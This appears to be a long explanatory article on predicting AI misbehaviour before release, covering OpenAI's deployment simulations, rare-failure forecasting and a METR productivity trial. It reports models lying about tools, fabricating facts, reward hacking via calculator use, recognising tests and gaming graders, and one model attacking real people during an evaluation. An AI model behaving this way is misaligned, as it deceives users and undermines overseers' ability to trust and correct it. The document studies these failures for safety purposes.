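The study draws on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues included only conversations with the "Thinking" versions, which reason in text before they answer, and only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. Software removed identifying details beforehand. The study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all traffic that reaches the models through other companies' software. Institutions often use models in these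 ways, so the results describe private users better than institutions such as councils or insurers.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI forbids or treats as sensitive, such as harassment, sexual material and help with violent crime. The other nine cover the model's conduct, mostly dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to have finished a task that it hasn't.

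Williams and colleagues preregistered their study on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, by lodging their predictions and the rules for judging them in an archive before they saw the results. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they lodged revised predictions, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. As they acknowledge, they made the forecasts they report before seeing any outcomes, but not entirely before the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the forecasts simply as preregistered. For earlier releases, Williams and colleagues worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

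After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in their comparisons. Both corrections weakened their case for the simulation. One mistake had made Challenging Prompts look less accurate than it was. The other was in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, recorded as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was.

### Which problems would get worse

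To forecast whether a problem would grow or shrink, Williams and colleagues compared the old model's simulated rate with the new model's for the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the nine categories of forbidden content that Challenging Prompts also covers. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation was wrong about GPT-5.2's sexual content, which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies although the simulated rate had fallen.

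Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Its prompts drew almost no extremist answers from any of the models, so it didn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. The real rate rose about eighteenfold at one launch and fell by more than half at the next. The simulation avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone having collected the right prompts.

Those 13 large changes matter more to a release decision, so it is reasonable to look at them separately, but nobody can identify them until the outcomes are known. Someone reading the forecasts before a launch has to consider all 27 cases, of which the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts 16. Across all the tracked categories, including the dishonest conduct that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation got the direction of 84% of the large changes right.

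### The assumption that nothing changes

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder than forecasting its direction, and here Williams and colleagues added a very simple baseline. It assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. They had predicted that the simulation would beat this baseline, and it did not. These are eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
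|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase the simple baseline missed completely. The simulation was also exactly right about help with violent crime. But it predicted half as many fabricated facts, and the actual number rose. It also predicted a clear increase in concealed uncertainty that did not occur.

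For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it had made the number of cases that then occurred. If the grader flagged K replies out of N and the forecast rate was p, then

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Like the Brier score, it is lower for better forecasts and rewards honest ones. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If chance alone had decided which scored better in each category, the simulation would have done at least this well about two times in three (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence in favour of the simulation. The forecasts of 6 March had not beaten the baseline either (p = 0.64).

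Common kinds of misbehaviour weigh most in this average, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then put the baseline ahead. If the simulation had matched the baseline on fabricated facts, it would have won on average. Better forecasts for a few common categories in a single launch could therefore have reversed the result, so it doesn't show that the simulation was useless.

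Williams and colleagues attribute the result partly to how little the rates changed. In nine of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's real rate was within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's. The simulation came closer than the baseline in only three of those nine, but in eight of the 11 categories with larger changes. This pattern is encouraging, though the categories can be sorted this way only once the outcomes are known, and a baseline that assumes no change will inevitably do badly where the change was large.

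The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues converted the prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the figures for the three earlier models. The simulation beat these estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because it had corrected the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI puts the median error across all the predictions at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Forecast and real rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and launch. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates run from less than 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so any method that ranks lying about tools above extremism will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about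 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes.

### Why the calculator forecast failed

Calculator hacking is a kind of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It was the only important new misalignment that OpenAI found in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated launch of GPT-5.1 and found it, which they call limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. With a sample of about 700,000, it should have caught any new kind of misalignment that occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

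The method would have discovered calculator hacking, but its worst error was in forecasting how often this would happen. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost gone away, when it had tripled.

A forecast like this can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people bring different requests to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. This second simulation has the right requests, so any remaining gap between it and reality comes from the simulated environment:

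real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ second simulation) × (second simulation ÷ forecast)

If the forecast is 4, the second simulation gives 6 and the real rate is 12, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. The environment accounts for a factor of 2 and the changed requests for a factor of 1.5. The two errors can also be in opposite directions, so a forecast may be accurate only because they cancel.

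The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the case of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since removed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI calls this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee how users will change.

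That optimism depends partly on the two models being similar. GPT-5.4 came out about three months after GPT-5.2, and most people probably asked it for much the same things. Changes in what users ask for could matter far more after a launch that let them do something really new.

Comparing the old model's simulated and real rates gives a rough warning of environment errors before a launch. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, a third below its real rate of 56.0, so there was reason to suspect that GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 was also too low. GPT-5.4's real rate turned out to be 63.4. Using the most recent conversations might also improve the forecast. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its instructions and other settings may explain some of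 this.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues also wanted to avoid evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because it may change the model's behaviour and so make the test a misleading guide to deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), usefully distinguishes the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to do so unprompted. A model may be able to identify a test when asked, yet never consider whether it is being tested while it works.

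Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to reason about being tested. To measure the ability, they showed separate copies of the model complete records and asked whether each came from real use or a test. To measure the tendency, they searched the model's reasoning text for remarks about being in an alignment test, and more broadly for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone grades or oversees the model.

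| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 1–29% |

Ordinary tests seem to have been recognisable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In real use, the 5% of false alarms mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations resembled real ones on all three measures, presumably because everything before the last reply is real.

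Recognising a test doesn't always influence what the model does. GPT-5.2 identified a mathematics competition as a test almost every time, but its reasoning rarely dwelt on the grading, and the correct answer doesn't depend on who is marking it. In the alignment tests, a monitor rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, and the ratings averaged 51 and 73. The averages for real and simulated conversations were both below 0.1. There could still be a problem despite these low averages, because the few conversations in which a model suspects a test may be the ones that raise questions about its honesty or its obedience to rules.

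Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models they studied respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The usual concern about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that models behave better when they know they are being watched. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57–84% of the test runs and 5–24% of the real cases, so agents sometimes suspect a test during real work too.

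The model's success depended on which test it thought it was taking. When it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately and had only six models. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test ranked the models usefully even though it got their rates wrong.

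This awareness seems to grow with capability. OpenAI's alignment researchers found that metagaming increased while they trained o3 and later models to be more capable, including in settings unrelated to safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

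Anthropic's models follow the same trend. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always voice it, so a search of the model's reasoning text would miss some of it.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review the records of an automated audit. A judge then scored each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the records scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or even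 in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, since the direction of the effect in OpenAI's study surprised its own researchers. Another commentator, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from misalignment remains low.

In its tests of models before their release, UK AISI also tracks how well people can monitor AI systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) describes the common practice of having one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. This matters for deployment simulation because its graders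 read the model's reasoning text to detect several kinds of dishonesty. If that text revealed less about a model's intentions, the forecast and the later check would miss the same lies.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's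 reasoning treats everything as a simulation.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent that repairs software may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each depends on files and services that have since changed and cannot all be rebuilt exactly. Letting the unreleased model act on live systems would be worse, because it might leak data or do the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

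Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools by writing the response each command would have produced. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a searchable store of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It could run some commands in the copied code and report the actual result. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without these resources, the judge mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

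The sessions were about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI's own staff using GPT-5.4 in Codex. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. The researchers then used the sessions to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour and found more misalignment in most categories. They report no real-use figures for GPT-5.5, so the coding version's predictions have not yet been tested.

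OpenAI also warns in its later account that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal an artificial environment even when the task comes from real work, and that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look fake to the next. A stronger judge than GPT-5.4 might already be able to tell the simulated settings from real ones. An institution testing a refund agent this way would face the same problem on a smaller scale, because it would need a convincing imitation of its payment and stock systems.

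### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-5.4 study as it stands, because it needs users' private conversations. Press coverage has not provided an independent check either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the favourable comparison, in which 92% of the directions of change were predicted correctly against 54%, but did not mention that the simulation did no better than assuming no change.

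Williams and colleagues tried a version of the forecast that outsiders could run, using a public collection of conversations called WildChat. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

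Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning text. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. This is better than one might expect from WildChat, a public collection of chats from the days of GPT-4. But the chats came from ChatGPT users, so WildChat may predict other companies' models less well. It also contains only chats, so auditors need another source to test agents.

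Since November 2026, four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have had more access under agreements with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. Apollo is placing a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

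thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. For deployment simulation there is a further gap. The first assessments concern models in training and in internal use, and the published list of resources doesn't mention customers' conversations. Unless assessors get those, or OpenAI reruns the analysis under their supervision, the public has to take the company's word for the rates against which it checks its forecasts.

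### New uses, new abilities and rare failures

A forecast based on old conversations assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues list changes that could make this assumption wrong, including new applications, new connections to outside tools, world events, seasonal changes, and privacy rules that alter which conversations they may use. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and they warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

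OpenAI had a similar problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. It reports that the model behaved in unwanted ways that it had not caught in its existing tests. Old conversations would probably not have helped much, since no earlier user could have given a model such long tasks. Because OpenAI had limited the model's use and was monitoring it, the company could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

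The method also misses rare failures. OpenAI estimates that its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, and even then one case is too few to estimate the true rate reliably. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling, but this works only if old conversations can provoke the failure at all.

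## Predicting failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose the clothing shop runs its refund agent on 1,000 old complaints and sees no serious failure. The true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. An agent with that rate would get through 1,000 complaints without a failure about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which is unlikely but still possible enough that the shop can't rule it out. Over a million complaints, the same agent would fail about 3,000 times.

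Rarer failures are easier still to miss. If a failure has probability p per use, and the uses are independent, then

chance of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tests and a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 uses. A shop that uses a model to handle 300 complaints a day takes about eleven months to reach 100,000. If 10,000 shops of that size rent the same model, they produce about 30 such failures a day in total. Each shop sees roughly one a year and may dismiss it as a one-off. The company that supplies the model could see the pattern, but only if the shops report their cases.

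Using an agent more can therefore produce surprises, even if the agent, its users and their requests stay the same as in testing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, because so many people use language models, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent. Wider use can also produce rare benefits. For example, one reply in 100,000 might point out that a batch of zips is faulty. Unlike rare failures, which can do harm unnoticed, rare successes help only if somebody notices them.

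If the shop runs 1,000 tests without a failure, it can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, far more than the number of complaints it has on file. Even replaying a million old conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, misses the rarest failures. Other researchers have tried to learn more from the tests in which nothing went wrong.

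### Near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, measures how likely a model is to give an unacceptable reply, whereas an ordinary test records only whether a given reply was acceptable. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so the same query (any single input) can get different replies. A query's elicitation probability is the share of replies, over many attempts, that show the behaviour the tester is looking for. For example, the refund agent might address the customer by the wrong name in one out of 20 replies to one complaint, and in one out of 10,000 replies to another. A single attempt at each would probably not show the error.

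*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with safety training on 313 harmful requests and found that single attempts can miss many failures. In the usual test, which takes only the reply each model builds from its most probable words, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests, so a buyer comparing them this way would have thought them equally safe. After 10,000 attempts at every request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by either measure, went from 0.3% to 18%.

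The probability of eliciting a harmful behavior varies enormously between queries, and much of the danger often comes from the few queries where it is highest. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest probabilities among the far larger number of queries a model receives after release.

### Extending a straight line

They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

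score = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1% becomes −1.53, 5% becomes −1.10 and 50% becomes 0.37. The conversion is useful because the score has no upper limit, whereas a straight line drawn through probabilities would soon rise above 1, which is impossible.

Next they take the ten highest scores. For each one they estimate the share of queries that score at least as high, and they fit a line to the logarithm of that share:

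log(share) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which every equal step up in score makes queries rarer by the same factor. They give a rough argument for this assumption, but only the results can justify it.

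To forecast for n queries, they look for the score Q that one query in n reaches. The share is then 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, this rearranges to

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The formula printed in their paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version with log n + b. Converting the score Q back to a probability gives the forecast, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

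Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent will get a customer's name wrong. It takes 999 old complaints, has the agent answer each one 1,000 times, and counts the wrong names. These invented figures lie exactly on a line, whereas real ones would scatter around it:

| Complaint | Share scoring this high | Chance of a wrong name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest of 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | −1.10 |
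| Second riskiest | 1 in 500 | 3.3% | −1.23 |
| Fifth riskiest | 1 in 200 | 1.7% | −1.40 |
| Tenth riskiest | 1 in 100 | 1% | −1.53 |
| Forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 14% | −0.67 |
| Forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 28% | −0.24 |
| Forecast | 1 in 1,000,000 | 44% | 0.19 |

The line through the ten riskiest complaints has a = −5.35 and b = −12.78. For 100,000 complaints, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 12.78) ÷ (−5.35) = −0.24, which converts to 28%. With the misprinted sign, the answer would have been 99%.

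If the agent had answered each of those ten riskiest complaints once, there would have been about an 80% chance that no reply used the wrong name. Yet the forecast is that one of the next 100,000 complaints will have at least a 28% chance of getting a reply with the wrong name. The shop can also read the ten complaints and, if most concern presents that one person ordered for another, change the agent's instructions before release.

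The method can also take more computation than testing directly. The shop generated almost a million replies to forecast what would happen in 100,000, so if it had 100,000 complaints on file, running them all would have taken far fewer. The method makes sense when queries are scarce, or when there is a way to find each probability with less computation.

### How the forecasts turned out

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 model-written requests for each. They used a small batch to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a held-back batch of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, then checked the forecast against that batch. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024.

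When 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst single query, 72% were that close across all the batch sizes. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so forecasts with errors of this size are still informative, such as a forecast of one in a million when the true value is one in 200,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so the minority of forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have been very far off.

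The simpler baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to estimate the extremes. Its average error was about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk of the worst query 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous because they reassure a developer who should be worried. But the straight line's forecasts are too high about two times in three, which can also keep a useful agent off the market or subject it to unnecessary checks. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this tendency to the usual way of estimating how rare the top scores are, which tilts the line towards high forecasts.

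For most of these tests, the researchers picked one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly those words. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller check, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted any reply with a telltale keyword. These forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When no tested query had reached a 50% chance of such a reply but a later one did, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

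Another experiment comes closer to what institutions do. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions an organisation gives a model, such as telling it to act as a patient assistant for a medical practice. The prompts covered fields such as sales, business and medicine. The researchers then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed the model seeking power, avoiding being switched off, or moving itself or important information elsewhere. Each prompt stands for one customer's setup, and the researchers forecast how likely the model was to pick that answer in the worst setup among tens of thousands. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. They warn that multiple-choice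 answers may not reflect how a model behaves when it has more freedom, as most agents do.

Nobody has checked such a forecast against a real deployment. The largest batch in these tests was at most a thousand times the size of the small one, a limit Jones and colleagues chose because getting the ground truth for billions of queries would be too expensive. They think the line could extend to larger scales. That is plausible, but whether it does is what a developer would most need to know.

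### Measuring smaller probabilities

Several papers in 2026 improved the first step, finding the probability that one query goes wrong. Angell and colleagues do it by importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with the behaviour, and then correct for the alteration. Each bad reply from the altered model counts only in proportion to how likely the original was to write it:

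estimate = average over replies of (1 if bad, 0 if not) × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the altered model)

Suppose an altered refund agent uses a wrong name in half its replies, and the original agent is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those replies. The original's estimated rate of wrong names is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the altered agent would contain about 250 wrong names, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies in experiments on harmful answers, flattery and invented facts.

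This removes the need for the fixed sentence, because a judge model can count any harmful reply, whatever its wording. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, another 2026 paper, also suggests using more precise estimates of single events as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could also study how rewording a request changes the risk. They had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. Some paraphrases were thousands of times more likely to get a harmful answer than the original. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 when each was asked 100 times in its original wording, and to 61 when each was asked 100 times in its riskiest paraphrase. A shop that tests one version of each complaint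 could therefore badly misjudge the risk from customers who word the same complaint differently.

Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. But their test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues split the paraphrases at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Most of the unseen queries were therefore new wordings of requests already used in the forecast, and the unseen group was little more than twice the size of the forecast group.

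Their method needs examples of bad replies to find the right adjustment, and for very rare failures there may be none. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the altered model towards the event with a substitute signal that measures how close it is getting. They estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even counting the computation used for training. They used small models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and events whose true probability they could verify independently, which is seldom possible for a failure such as an agent deleting a database. Each estimate also applies to only one fixed input.

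Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model does not have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the replies. Each stage of the search keeps the worst replies and tries prompts similar to the ones that produced them. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, a reply that survives three stages belongs to roughly the worst thousandth. With as few as 200 queries, Eshra and colleagues estimated the chance of extremely long replies, which cost more for customers who pay by length, from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are built by turning random numbers into word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities do not estimate how often anything happens in deployment. The probabilities are useful for comparing models under identical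 conditions.

### Queries unlike the tested ones

The forecast depends on future queries resembling the tested ones, however precisely researchers measure each query. Jones and colleagues drew both batches from the same source and did not test what happens when the sources differ. They note that attackers adapt and that people may use models in new ways as capabilities change.

Even if the users stay the same, a small test can miss a dangerous kind of query. If one complaint in 10,000 is of that kind, it has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 tests but is almost certain to appear among 100,000 uses. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores come only from ordinary complaints, and the line doesn't predict failures on the dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum found errors that fit this account when they ran the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection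 of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each message by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and forecast from 44 messages at a time. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the scale where each model's forecast was worst. The errors were not consistently larger or smaller for larger models.

This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, where the line was usually too high. The test sets may explain the difference. In the earlier study, one model wrote the requests from similar instructions, so they probably varied less than real people's messages do, and most of the test batches were larger. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 messages using other scores, the forecast was too high on average for four of the five. An institution cannot treat the method's errors as a safety margin, because they can go in either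 direction.

Giving an agent a new role makes the problem worse. Suppose the refund agent does well for a year and the shop then lets it pay suppliers' invoices. The thousand old complaints contain no invoices, so their scores, including the ten highest, can't show how it might mishandle one. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret from people trying to extract it. The forecast's squared error more than quadrupled when the model was tested on only the mildest attempts and then deployed against the others. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of queries can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, since two unusual queries among 100,000 hardly change an average. Finding that this month's complaints look like last month's is therefore only weak evidence that their worst cases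 are similar.

The shop can partly correct the forecast for kinds of query that appeared in its tests. If high-scoring queries might be up to ten times as common in use as in testing, it can run the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the example with the names, it would plan for 44% instead of 28%. There is no way to choose that multiplier for a kind of query that never appeared in the tests.

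Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast, instead of improving the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test group and a large deployment group, forecast the model's failures in the deployment group from the test group, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Without a rule against increasing risk, however, training made one model more predictable partly by making it riskier, and its highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. In early runs on the toxic messages, the forecasts improved because the models had broken down and replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the models usable and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups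 of messages. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. Each kind of query also had to be available for training, so the approach does not yet help forecast failures in an unforeseen role.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, on real queries. The highest elicitation probability seen so far shows how close the agent has come to a failure, and the line shows how much longer the deployment can probably continue at low risk. For the invoices, the shop could have a clerk approve the agent's first thousand payments, and meanwhile run the same invoices many times through a copy of the agent that cannot pay anyone. The shop could then forecast failures in the next 100,000 invoices from scores on the new job instead of from complaints about torn linings.

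## Two tests of how useful AI is at real work

The shop's worst invoice errors are hard to forecast because they are rare. The shop also hopes AI will save staff time, which is hard to measure for a different reason. Staff do each job only once, so the shop can't observe both how long a job takes with AI and how long the same job would have taken without it. Otherwise, a few hundred jobs should be enough to measure the saving, since it should appear in almost every job.

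A randomised trial gets around this by letting chance decide which jobs people do with AI. With enough jobs, those done with AI and those done without it will be about equally hard on average, so any difference in average time is probably due to AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial on experienced programmers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost everyone misjudged the result, including the programmers themselves after they had finished.

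### METR's trial of early 2025

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their own project for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they were free to use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers were paid $150 an hour and usually recorded their screens. They reported how long each job took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each.

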